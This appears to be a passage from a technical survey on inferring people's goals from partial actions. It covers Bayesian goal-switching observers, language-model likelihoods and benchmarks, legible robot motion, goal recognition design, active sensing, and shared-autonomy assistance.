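Yin and colleagues model an observer who allows for changes of goal and also infers the rationality parameter, which they call α. Before each move, the observer adjusts the posterior as in the changing-goal model, except that each pair of goals can have its own switch probability. The observer then averages the likelihood of the next move under each goal over the possible values of α, and updates the probabilities of the goals and the values of α.

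The test used 500 simulated trajectories through a grid with obstacles and 45 candidate goals. The agent chose a new goal at random every 30 to 100 steps, along with a new α between 0.1 and 30. The versions that didn't infer α fixed it at 4.

| Observer's model | Mean posterior of the true goal |
|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed α | 0.17 |
| Fixed goal, inferred α | 0.16 |
| Switching goal, fixed α | 0.31 |
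| Switching goal, inferred α | 0.34 |

Giving each goal an equal probability would put 0.02 on the true goal. Allowing for switches nearly doubles the average confidence in the true goal. Inferring α adds a little more, but only when the model also allows switches. An observer who assumes a fixed goal has to explain every turn as noise, which distorts the estimate of α. Yin and colleagues show a case where the agent's α was 2 but the observer assumed 8. The switching model with a fixed α changed its inference sharply between two consecutive steps, while the version that inferred α stayed stable.

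The test favours the switching model because the simulated agents changed goals at random and moved as the Boltzmann-rational model assumes. The averages cover every moment of each trajectory, so they don't show how much confidence drops after a switch or how long it takes to recover. The chance of keeping the same goal determines how quickly the observer discounts earlier evidence, but the published formula for it is wrong because it gives a negative number with 45 goals.

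In tests on recorded pedestrians, Yin and colleagues measured errors in predicted position, not confidence in the true goal. They also ran eight trials with a flying robot and a four-legged robot, in which a person changed the robots' goals during the run. In the two trials they illustrate, the inferred goal changed to match the real one each time.

In *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, Ong, Quieta and Basura studied goal changes in human players who controlled a nurse in a simulated hospital where new tasks and emergencies kept arising. They report that their model inferred the players' intentions very well. Switches like these are easier to anticipate than random ones if the observer can also see the emergency, because the observer can raise its estimated probability of a switch when an alarm sounds and keep it low otherwise.

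## What do language and language models add to the inference?

An alarm can point to a nurse's next goal before the nurse has moved, and so can a spoken request. If the person says something, u, the observer treats it like any other evidence and multiplies in its probability:

P(g | u, x) ∝ P(g) · P(u | g) · P(x | g)

In the two-goal example, suppose the walker makes a remark that is four times as likely from someone heading for A as from someone heading for B. The remark raises the posterior of A from 50% to 80% before the walker moves. A first step to the left then raises it to 97%, compared with 88% without the remark.

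P(u | g) is the difficult term because people can word the same request in countless ways. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, can supply this term because it assigns a probability to every possible sentence.

### An instruction to an assistant

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this in a two-player version of the gem maze. A human, the principal, wants one of four gems. A robot, the assistant, can fetch keys and unlock doors but can't pick up gems. The human gives one instruction at the start, and an onlooker tries to infer which gem the pair is after.

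For each gem, their model finds the probability of the instruction as follows:

1. It plans the best way for the two players to get the gem, as if they were a single agent.
2. It picks out the robot's important actions in that plan, such as handing over a key, and ignores ordinary steps.
3. If there are any such actions, it assumes a 95% chance that the human speaks. If there are none, it assumes 5%.
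4. The Curie version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gives the probability of the exact sentence, based on those actions and seven examples of similar requests.

The model then updates the posterior with Boltzmann-rational step probabilities as the players move.

In one maze, the human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The yellow and blue gems are nearest that door, the red gem is nearer a red door, and the human can reach the green gem without help. The request therefore leaves yellow and blue as the likely goals. With these settings, silence would raise the probability that the green gem is the goal from 25% to 86%, because the human needs the robot's help to get any other gem.

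Ying and colleagues showed 20 animations to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. These are the average probabilities of the true gem:

| Observer | Before any movement | Middle judgement | Last judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| People, actions and instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Model, actions and instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

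The instruction alone gave people more confidence in the true gem than the first half of the actions did. In the blue-door maze, people who saw only the actions caught up at step 30 of 39, when the robot unlocked the door. But the instruction often left two gems possible, and the players' early moves rarely favoured one over the other. People therefore became confident much earlier with an instruction, but became nearly certain only after seeing the later actions.

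The model's Brier score before any movement also improved, from 0.75 to about 0.36. The published scores are a quarter of these, apparently because the researchers divided by the number of gems.

The model's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the judgements of people who saw the instructions, and at 0.925 in the condition without them. Hiding the instructions from the model but not from the people is a better test of the language part, and it lowers the correlation from 0.965 to 0.87. The instructions therefore explain part of people's judgements, though the actions explain most of them.

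The model could be overconfident because it assumes that the robot already knows the goal. Ying and colleagues admit this is odd, since there would then be no need for an instruction. A real assistant may fetch the blue key only because the human asked for it. Fetching the key would then add no evidence about the gem, but the model would still count it as evidence. The researchers also wrote the instructions themselves, so the test includes no careless or misleading ones.

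### Language models that score actions

A language model can also supply the likelihood of the actions. This is useful in a home, where the observer needs to know how likely someone is to open the fridge, given which item they want and where they think that item is.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses 134 simulated videos of a person looking for household objects, with 300 questions about the person's goals and 300 about their beliefs. For each question, the method compares two explanations of the person's behaviour. It multiplies the probabilities of the actions under each explanation and picks the one with the higher product.

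The probabilities come mainly from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Training a model of that size for the task is expensive, so the researchers trained a much smaller one, with 8 billion parameters instead of 405 billion, on 1,000 simulated videos. They then used the change in the small model to correct the large one:

P(a) ∝ P_large(a) · P_small, trained(a) / P_small, untrained(a)

If training triples the small model's probability for opening a cabinet, the large model's probability for that action also triples, before rescaling.

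With both video and text, the method answered 81.3% of all questions and 76.9% of goal questions correctly, while people scored 93.0% and 88.5%. With text alone, it scored 72.9% on goal questions. Language models that answered directly from the same text did much worse: 51.4% for DeepSeek-R1, 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 34.0% for GPT-4. However, these models had no training on the simulator, and stronger ones have come out since.

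Changing the source of the action probabilities shows where the improvement comes from:

| Model that scores the actions | Accuracy on goal questions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, untrained | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, corrected by a small model | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, corrected by a small model | 77.8% |

Training on the task mattered more than size. The trained 8B model did better than the untrained 405B one, and a newer 70B model did as well as the 405B one when both had the correction. About four fifths of the gain from correcting the 405B model came from one of the four kinds of goal question, on which its accuracy rose from 21% to 77%. Given text alone, GPT-4 answered only 3% of these questions correctly. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 must have been making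 a systematic mistake.

The new method's lead over earlier work is modest. The best previous Bayesian method, which used a trained Llama 2 7B, scored 73.3% on goals, or about 11 fewer correct answers out of 300. The new method still scored 75% to 76% on goals when the researchers moved the stories to places such as a medieval castle or outer space.

### Language models that propose goals

Scoring actions still requires a list of goals. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) generate the list with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Given one to three demonstrations of a task, the model proposes goals written as short computer programs, such as one for putting the utensils in a pot upright, in order of size. A planning program then scores each proposal by how sensible the demonstrations would be if that were the goal. The vision-language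 model uses the scores to propose better goals, and the cycle repeats.

The score is higher for goals that are specific as well as achievable. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. If only one in ten ordinary ways of moving the mug would keep it upright, the movement favours "on the coaster, kept upright" over "on the coaster" by ten to one. Three such demonstrations would favour the more specific goal by a thousand to one.

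In a simulated 2D world, the researchers tested whether a robot could use the inferred goal to do the task correctly in a new layout. They compared the full method with the same vision-language model working without the planner's scores:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

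Without the scores, extra demonstrations hardly helped. On a real robot arm, the full method inferred the right goal in 75% of trials, but there were only four tasks and it succeeded on the same three each time. The version without scores never inferred the right goal. With three demonstrations, the inferred program led to the right behaviour in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the scores.

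This method can't yet infer a goal from a partial trajectory. It assigns zero likelihood to any goal that the demonstration doesn't achieve, so it would rule out the true goal until the person had finished. Zandonati and colleagues list inference during the task as future work.

### Asking a language model directly

The simplest approach is to show a language model the unfinished record and ask what the person is trying to do. Few studies vary how much of the record the model receives.

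*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four kinds of planning problem, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. The problems had about 14 candidate goals on average. The language model had to give every goal a probability, name the most probable goal or goals, and then explain its answer. For comparison, the researchers used a landmark method, which identifies the steps each goal requires and counts how many have already happened.

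They count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first, which rewards naming many goals. The last three columns show top-1 accuracy with ties broken at random, to correct for this.

| Method | 10% of actions | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% | Top-1 at 10% | Top-1 at 50% | Top-1 at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 59% | 69% | 87% | 99% | 39% | 64% | 89% |
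| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 86% | 97% | 28% | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 55% | 79% | 15% | 32% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 38% | 45% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 21% | 25% | 3% | 6% | 24% |

When only 10% of the actions are visible and ties are broken at random, the landmark method beats GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o do only a little better than picking a goal at random, which would be right about 10% of the time. Without random tie-breaking, GPT-OSS-20B appears to beat the landmark method, but it returns 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Qwen's low scores partly reflect empty or garbled answers.

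GPT-4o names fewer goals as it sees more actions, so its top-1 accuracy doubles, although the 32% it reaches is still poor for a complete record. Gusmão and colleagues are therefore too harsh in concluding that the model fails to use additional evidence, which they base on its accuracy being about the same with 10% of the actions as with 100%.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did better than GPT-5.4. It generated between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200. The required format put the probabilities before the explanation, so a model could work through the problem first only if it did so before starting its answer. GPT-OSS-20B probably did this and GPT-5.4 probably didn't, at least not at length. If so, the comparison reflects the settings more than the models' abilities.

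The visible actions are also a random selection from the whole plan, not a prefix, so even the 10% version may include the last action. The prompt didn't mention that actions were missing, and some models rejected the sequence as impossible.

### Screens and cameras

In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on prefixes of video clips as well as on full clips. They recorded the screens of 54 people using unfamiliar software such as Photoshop and Excel, and asked them to think aloud. The models saw silent clips, averaging about 25 seconds, and chose the user's immediate goal from four options. With the full clip, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 71.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.8%, GPT-4o 61.2% and InternVideo2.5-8B 43.8%.

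Accuracy rose as the models were given 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of each clip. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B gained more, and more steadily, than the weaker open models. Each portion was shown as 32 still images, so longer portions covered more time in less detail. The clips were short pieces of sessions that lasted half an hour on average, so the result applies to goals such as making a progress bar, not to the purpose of the whole session.

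*EgoToM* (2025) asked models to identify the goal of a person wearing a camera and varied how much of the past they received. Longer written descriptions helped models such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo. Longer video helped much less because the models received the same number of images, spread over more time. With enough context, most models chose the right goal from three options more than 80% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for people.

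Other studies test only one trajectory length, so they can show whether a model can identify a goal from this kind of record, but not how early. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used phone logs from 90 people, who stated their intentions as they switched apps, and a larger set of generated examples. Training small open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on this data improved their descriptions of the user's intentions by up to 32 percentage points, but the models saw complete sequences of actions.

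In *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best vision-language model chose the right goal from a list 84% of the time on a test with recordings from wearable devices, but models produced a relevant goal only 55% of the time without a list. An assistant watching a screen usually has no list. It may also be watching someone with no particular goal, so *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes recordings of aimless browsing for which the right answer is to suggest nothing. The benchmark's correct answers come from agreement among annotators, not from the users, so a high score would show that a model's answers resemble those of human observers.

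### Is the stated confidence calibrated?

None of these results from questioning models directly shows whether the models' stated confidence in a goal is calibrated. Gusmão and colleagues asked for probabilities but scored only the top-ranked goals. From reading some of the explanations, they describe all four models as overconfident when few actions are visible. They also found that GPT-4o favoured whichever goal came first in the list, although a posterior should not depend on the order of the list.

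The nearest test of calibration used general statements about people. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B read 200 emails from each of 18 people, wrote statements about them, such as that someone was probably a frequent traveller, and rated its confidence in each statement from 1 to 10. The participants judged 76% of the statements correct. The Brier score, counting only the squared error for each statement, was 0.17, and most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored only slightly worse, at 0.18. A version that couldn't look up its relevant earlier statements scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

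## Can a goal be made plain sooner?

A better observer can infer more from a trajectory but can't add evidence to it. In the two-goal example, the first four moves of someone who walks straight up reveal nothing to any observer about which goal they have. The goal becomes clear sooner only if the walker takes a different route, someone changes the room, or the observer does more than watch.

### Choosing a revealing path

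*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion. Motion is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. If a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles, moving its hand straight there is predictable, but swinging it out to the right first, away from the other bottle, is more legible.

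Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score legibility as a weighted average of the true goal's posterior along the path. On a grid, it is

legibility = Σ f(t) · P(g* | prefix up to t) / Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) shrinks as the movement goes on, so early confidence counts more. With equal weights, the score would be the average height of the path's confidence curve. Predictability is exp(−cost of the path), so it is highest for the path with the lowest cost.

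The next table shows scores for three routes to A in the two-goal example, with a weight of 6 after the first move, 5 after the second, and so on down to 1.

| Route | Posterior of A after 1 move | After 2 | After 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left, up, up, up, up | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| up, up, left, left, up, up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| up, up, up, up, left, left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

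All three routes are six moves long, so they are equally predictable, and the walker can take the most legible one without making the trip longer or less predictable. In open space there is usually a single shortest path, and a path that bends away from the other goal is longer and less expected. Sometimes bending doesn't help. If C is also a candidate, a walker heading there can't do better than go straight up, because a step to either side would suggest A or B.

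To plan a legible movement, Dragan and Srinivasa start from the lowest-cost path and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score. The robot exaggerates its movement as a result, although nobody programmed it to. This exaggeration may grow without limit. In their main example, the cost of reaching a goal grows with the square of the distance, so the left-hand goal keeps becoming less probable as the robot swings farther to the right. They therefore limit the path's cost.

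### Do people name the goal sooner?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online for a test with three characters: a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person whose head was cropped out so that their gaze couldn't reveal the goal. Each character reached for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants watched a video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came.

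Legible paths scored 6.75 on average and predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at a random moment would score 2.5. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. This small effect is understandable because the paths didn't differ much. For HERB, the legible path scored 0.67 under the model and the predictable one 0.63.

Other participants imagined how the character would move and then rated how well the video matched. The predictable path matched better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected HERB to do and got five different answers. One thought that if the robot's big hand went straight, it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would grasp the bottle from above. A robot can't easily match or exploit people's expectations if they all differ.

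A second experiment tested how much exaggeration is useful. Each of 297 people saw the dot follow one of seven paths, from a straight line to a very wide swing. Scores rose until the cost limit reached 40, then stayed level up to 320, the limit for the widest swing. Many people who saw the widest swing either named the goal almost at once or waited until the end, so Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that the middle of the movement was confusing. They showed 90 other people only the first half. People were more confident, and more often right, with a limit of 40 than with the straight line or the widest swing. With the widest swing, they were also more likely to think that the dot was going to neither goal.

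An observer with the "none of these" hypothesis described earlier also becomes less sure of A once the walker has gone past A's column.

Later work mostly supports the basic finding. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several studies in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better, and others in which it made people feel safer or more comfortable. *Through the Clutter* (2024) reports that a survey of ten methods for producing legible motion ranked the method by Bodden and colleagues first. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that in hallways the benefit also depends on whether the person is distracted.

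In all these studies, people watch robots or videos and infer the goal. The calculation in the table also applies when a machine infers a person's goal, and turning early adds no distance when several routes are equally short. Exaggerating the movement is riskier. Its effect was weakest for the human character, whose viewers were usually right but took longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa think people lose confidence quickly when a human moves even slightly oddly. A machine trained on recordings of ordinary walks might have the same weakness.

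### Rooms where the routes part early

The layout of a room can make people reveal their goals even when they aren't trying to. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) give the example of an airport where security staff want to know early which gate a passenger is heading for. They propose a measure called *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps someone can take along a shortest route to one goal while still being on a shortest route to another.

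The airport has the same layout as the two-goal example. Each gate is six moves away, and a walker heading to either one could sensibly start with four moves up, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier directly above the start lowers it to 0, because the walker must then begin by going left or right. Both gates are still six moves away.

Finding the longest shared stretch by listing every route is slow. Keren and colleagues instead use a planning program to route two imaginary travellers, one to each goal, and count each step they take together as very slightly shorter than a normal step. The planner therefore keeps the pair together for as long as it can. The reductions add up to less than one step, so neither traveller gains by making a detour. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the longest shared stretch. On grid problems, this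 was about 50 times faster than searching through the routes.

To shorten the stretch, their program tries blocking actions one at a time. It needs to consider only actions on the two routes that currently share the longest stretch, because blocking anything else would leave that stretch intact. It also rejects any change that makes a goal more expensive to reach. These are the results with half an hour per problem:

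| Kind of problem | Problems improved | Average reduction, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on a grid | 21% | 3.45 |
| IPC-Grid+, another grid domain | 47% | 3.36 |
| Delivering packages | 14% | 3.46 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 9% | 1 |

When blocking actions helped, the improvement was usually large. But for most problems, either no improvement was possible without lengthening the shortest route to some goal, or the program ran out of time before finding one. A designer willing to accept slightly longer routes would have more options.

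The guarantee also assumes that everyone takes a shortest route. With the barrier in place, a Boltzmann-rational walker heading for A (β = 1) has a 79% chance of going left first, up from 44%. The expected gain in log odds from the first step rises from 0.76 to 1.36, and the average posterior of A after that step rises from 65% to 76%. The barrier helps, but it doesn't provide the certainty that a designer might expect from a worst-case distinctiveness of 0. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to people who don't take the best route.

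Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2024), in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested redesigned workspaces with people. Their program simulates the best path to each goal in a possible layout and scores the layout higher when the true goal's probability is further above that of the next most likely goal. It then moves objects and adds virtual barriers to raise the total score.

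In one study, 12 people wearing headsets that displayed the barriers took turns with a robot arm to pick up cubes from a table. The robot had to infer which cube the person was reaching for. When it had seen less than half of the reach, its top guess was right significantly more often in the redesigned workspace than in the original one. People's hands also moved more consistently. Rearranging the cubes reduced the variance of hand positions by 17%, adding barriers reduced it by 45%, and doing both reduced it by 61%.

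In the other study, 20 people played *Overcooked* alone in four kitchens. The most legible kitchen gave the best or nearly the best accuracy, except when the system had seen 30% of a movement. Tung and colleagues explain that their program penalises wrong guesses more on longer movements, so it traded accuracy at that point for accuracy later.

These results cover only top-1 accuracy, so they don't show whether the probabilities were well calibrated. Unlike Keren and colleagues' program, this one wasn't required to keep routes short. Tung and colleagues leave open whether complicated layouts tire people, and whether people would keep moving the same way once the barriers were gone.

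### Observers that ask or go and look

An observer can also look for better evidence. To compare possible questions or places to look, it can use *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer should reduce its uncertainty on average:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) · H(after that answer)

H is the *entropy* of the posterior, −Σ P(g) · log₂ P(g), in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 0 when the goal is certain.

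Suppose the observer of the two-goal grid can't see the walker but can put a sensor on one square. The walker picks one of the 15 shortest routes to its goal at random. Two thirds of the routes to either goal cross the square above the start, so a sensor there would provide no information about the goal. The square to the left of the start is on a third of the routes to A and none of the routes to B. If a sensor there goes off, the goal must be A. If it doesn't, the probability of A falls from 50% to 40%. The expected information gain from this sensor is 0.19 bits.

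Asking is usually more informative. In the three-goal example, after two moves up, C has a posterior of 57% and A and B have 22% each. If the walker answers truthfully, "Are you going to C?" gives 0.99 bits and "Are you going to A?" gives 0.75. But the question also has to be easy to answer. If people misunderstood the question about C and answered it wrongly one time in five, it would give only 0.27 bits, and the question about A would be better. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026), a robot picks the visual feature, such as colour or shape, that best separates the objects a person might mean, and words the question so that it is easy to answer. It identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test with 120 scenes, though it had no movement to observe.

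Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, also point out that moving a camera or a robot to observe someone may take time away from another task. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, set that problem aside and study an observer whose only task is to infer the goal. The observer moves around a simulated grid and sees the unobstructed parts of a five-by-five patch in front of it. The person it is watching has three possible goals and follows the best route on a private map of travel penalties, so their path may look odd to the observer.

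The observer keeps a probability for every combination of goal and position, and updates these even when it sees nobody. If the person isn't where someone heading for A would be, A becomes less likely. The planning version chooses its next move by simulating possible futures and favoring those with a high Σ P(g)², its expected confidence in the true goal. This objective is closely related to information gain. Raising expected confidence lowers the observer's expected Brier score, while reducing entropy lowers its expected log loss.

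These are the results on the larger grid, by the observer's starting distance from the person. Convergence here is the share of the episode that remains once the true goal's probability reaches 50% and stays at or above that level.

| Observer | Convergence, 3 cells away | 10 cells away | Final posterior of the true goal, 3 cells away | 10 cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
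| Searches, then follows | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Goes to the person's likeliest position | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Plans ahead | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The first two observers don't use an empty view as evidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds of inference the same observations, the one that used empty views did better in every setting. Planning ahead helped much less. In four of the six settings, the planner converged later than the simple rule of heading for the person's most likely position, which doesn't consider the goals when choosing a move. Zhang and colleagues think the planner didn't look far enough ahead, since it planned only about four steps ahead on the larger grid.

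An observer that works alongside the person can create situations that reveal the goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would act differently. They score each situation by adding up the differences between the predicted actions for every pair of goals. In one example, a person and a robot have fetched ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches what is still missing but lets the person put the kale in the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish. Ghose and colleagues argue that a robot that only sought information would often get in the way, so their robot also takes progress on the task into account. In their cooking and hide-and-seek tests, it inferred goals earlier and more accurately than the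 alternatives.

A robot that influences the person's moves has to account for that in the likelihood. In the three-goal example, a first step up normally lowers the probability of A from 33% to 28%. If the robot is blocking the square to the left, the same step should raise it to 39%, because someone heading for A had no other good move.

### When the two sides expect different things

Most recognisers assume that people move as if nobody were watching. *WoRD* lists this among its assumptions under the usual name, the *keyhole* setting. A person who moves in order to be understood breaks this assumption, as does an observer who expects the movement to communicate the goal when the person is just walking.

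Suppose one observer of the three-goal example expects ordinary Boltzmann-rational movement with β = 1. Another expects the walker to make the most revealing sensible move 90% of the time: left for A, right for B and up for C. The other three moves share the remaining 10% equally. This is the posterior each observer gives A when the walker is going there:

| Walker's moves | Observer who expects ordinary movement | Observer who expects revealing movement |
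|---|---|---|
| left | 74% | 93% |
| up | 28% | 3% |
| up, up, left, left | 91% | 50% |

In this example, assuming too little cooperation is safer than assuming too much. If the walker is trying to be clear, the first observer still gets the right answer but is less confident than it could be. The second observer makes a worse mistake when the walker isn't trying to be clear. After the walker takes one step up, this observer is 93% sure the goal is C because it assumes anyone going to A would have turned left, but an ordinary walker bound for A goes up first 44% of the time.

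Assuming too little can also cause mistakes, especially when someone is teaching. Suppose a person wants to show a robot that plates belong on the left side of a shelf, and the bowls happen to be there already. Putting a plate away would leave the robot unsure whether plates go on the left or next to the bowls. A teacher might move the bowls to the right first, so that the demonstration fits only one rule. A robot that assumes the person is just doing the task may conclude that moving the bowls is part of it. A robot that assumes it is being taught would look for the teacher's reason, but it would also read lessons into the habits of someone who was only tidying up. The same difficulty arises in assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person whose objective it doesn't know.

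An observer could infer the person's intention to inform along with the goal, as Fisac and colleagues do with β. It could also show the person what it has inferred. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot with no goal of its own helps someone steer. Its movements show which goal it has inferred for the user, and the share of control it takes shows its confidence, so a user who sees it heading for the wrong object has a chance to correct it.

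## When should a helper act before it is sure?

A robot that helps someone steer also has to decide when to start helping. Suppose that helping towards the right goal saves the person some time (the gain) and helping towards a wrong one costs them some (the loss). If the goal has a posterior of p, helping is worthwhile on average when

p · gain > (1 − p) · loss

which rearranges to

p > loss / (gain + loss)

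If correct help saves 4 seconds and wrong help wastes 12, the helper should act once the probability of a goal exceeds 12/16, or 75%. When the walker on the two-goal grid goes up, up, left, the posterior probability of goal A stays at 50% for two steps and reaches 88% at the third, so the helper should start then.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the guesses a helper rates at 80% are right 60% of the time, it will act on them and the person will lose an average of 2.4 seconds each time. The helper also has to know the gain and the loss, which depend on what the person cares about and can change along the way. Near the end of a walk, when correct help might save only 1 second, the threshold rises to 0.92.

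### What the threshold leaves out

Some actions help whatever the goal is. Imagine that the walker is steering a motorised wheelchair across the grid, and that the chair can also move by itself. At the start, neither goal is anywhere near the threshold. But moving up brings the chair closer to both goals, and this stays true for four squares. To find such actions, the helper can compare actions instead of goals:

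expected cost of a = Σ P(g | x) · cost(a, g)

Here cost(a, g) is the cost of taking action a and then continuing to g. After a move up, either goal is five moves away. After a move left, A is five moves away and B is seven, an average of six, so moving up is better. The chair can move up four times before its next move has to depend on the goal, because A and B then lie in opposite directions.

Waiting can also help, because the next step may reveal a mistake. When the posterior of A has just reached 88%, helping at once saves 2.1 seconds on average. If the helper watches one more step, there is about a 10% chance that the person steps to the right, in which case the posterior falls to 50% and the helper does not act. Waiting for this step raises the average saving to 2.5 seconds, so it is better unless the delay reduces the saving by more than 0.4 seconds.

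Finally, help changes the movement that the observer is using as evidence. Suppose the posterior of A is 60% and the chair moves left by itself. An observer who counts this as the person's own step will raise the posterior to 92%, although the person has done nothing. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that formulas using only the start and the current position have this problem. The whole-path formula described earlier is one of them. Their remedy is to calculate the likelihood from the person's joystick commands u alone:

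P(commands | g) = Π P(uₜ | xₜ, g)

where xₜ is the position at the time of each command. Some feedback can remain even so. In their experiments, an object becomes more probable while the robot's hand stays near it, and the robot may have brought the hand there itself.

### Blending by confidence

In *shared autonomy*, a person and a machine steer together. For example, someone who can't use their arms well might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, describe many such systems with one formula:

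movement = (1 − α) · U + α · P

U is the person's command, P is the movement the robot predicts they want, and α is the robot's share of control. The simple threshold rule is the case where α jumps from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should rise with the robot's confidence, which they measured in their study as

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a fixed limit. This is not a posterior. It rises as the hand approaches an object, whether or not the earlier movement fits that object.

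Eight students moved their arms in front of a camera to make a robot grasp one of two objects. In the mode Dragan and Srinivasa call timid, the robot's share of control, α, rose gradually and never reached 1. In the aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The researchers gave the robot the correct goal in half of the trials. In the other half, it predicted the nearest object, which was wrong until the person had moved closer to the right one.

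Trials took about 28 seconds on average, and took 30 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. Timid help was faster when the robot was wrong, but aggressive help was faster for every participant when the robot was right and the object was hard to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. By the threshold rule, this means that, compared with timid help, aggressive help added about five times as much time when the robot was wrong as it saved when the robot was right.

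People mostly preferred the faster mode, but some chose timid help on easy tasks because they felt more in control. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the right amount of help depends partly on the individual user.

The robot's help also affected the evidence about a person's goal. When the robot was aggressive, people moved less precisely, which made their goal harder to infer. But when it set off for the wrong object, they quickly moved against it, and this resistance is easy to detect.

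*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses a threshold. A language model proposes goals for a robot arm on a table, such as opening a cabinet. The robot helps only when a goal's posterior exceeds 0.8, and even then its share of control, α, is just 0.1. Such a small share reduces both the harm from wrong help and the benefit of correct help, so it isn't in itself a reason to lower the threshold. The robot also gives up control entirely if the person's command points away from what every proposed goal would require.

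Twelve people tried Fu and colleagues' system, two rival systems and unassisted control. With Fu and colleagues' system, they finished about as quickly and as often as when steering alone, but spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 liked it best. One of the rivals, CASPER, carries out a whole task by itself once the goal is confirmed. It often inferred the wrong task, and people lost time overriding it until it found the right one.

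### Acting on the whole posterior

The wheelchair could move up without knowing its user's goal, and a robot arm can often do something similar. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, choose the robot's action a by minimising

Σ P(g | commands) · Q(x, u, a, g)

Q is the expected cost, from now until the end, of taking action a in situation x when the person has given command u and has goal g. The calculation assumes that the robot will learn the true goal immediately after this action. This assumption gives *hindsight optimisation* its name and makes the problem simple enough to solve 50 times a second. It also means the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable because the person's continuing commands provide evidence anyway.

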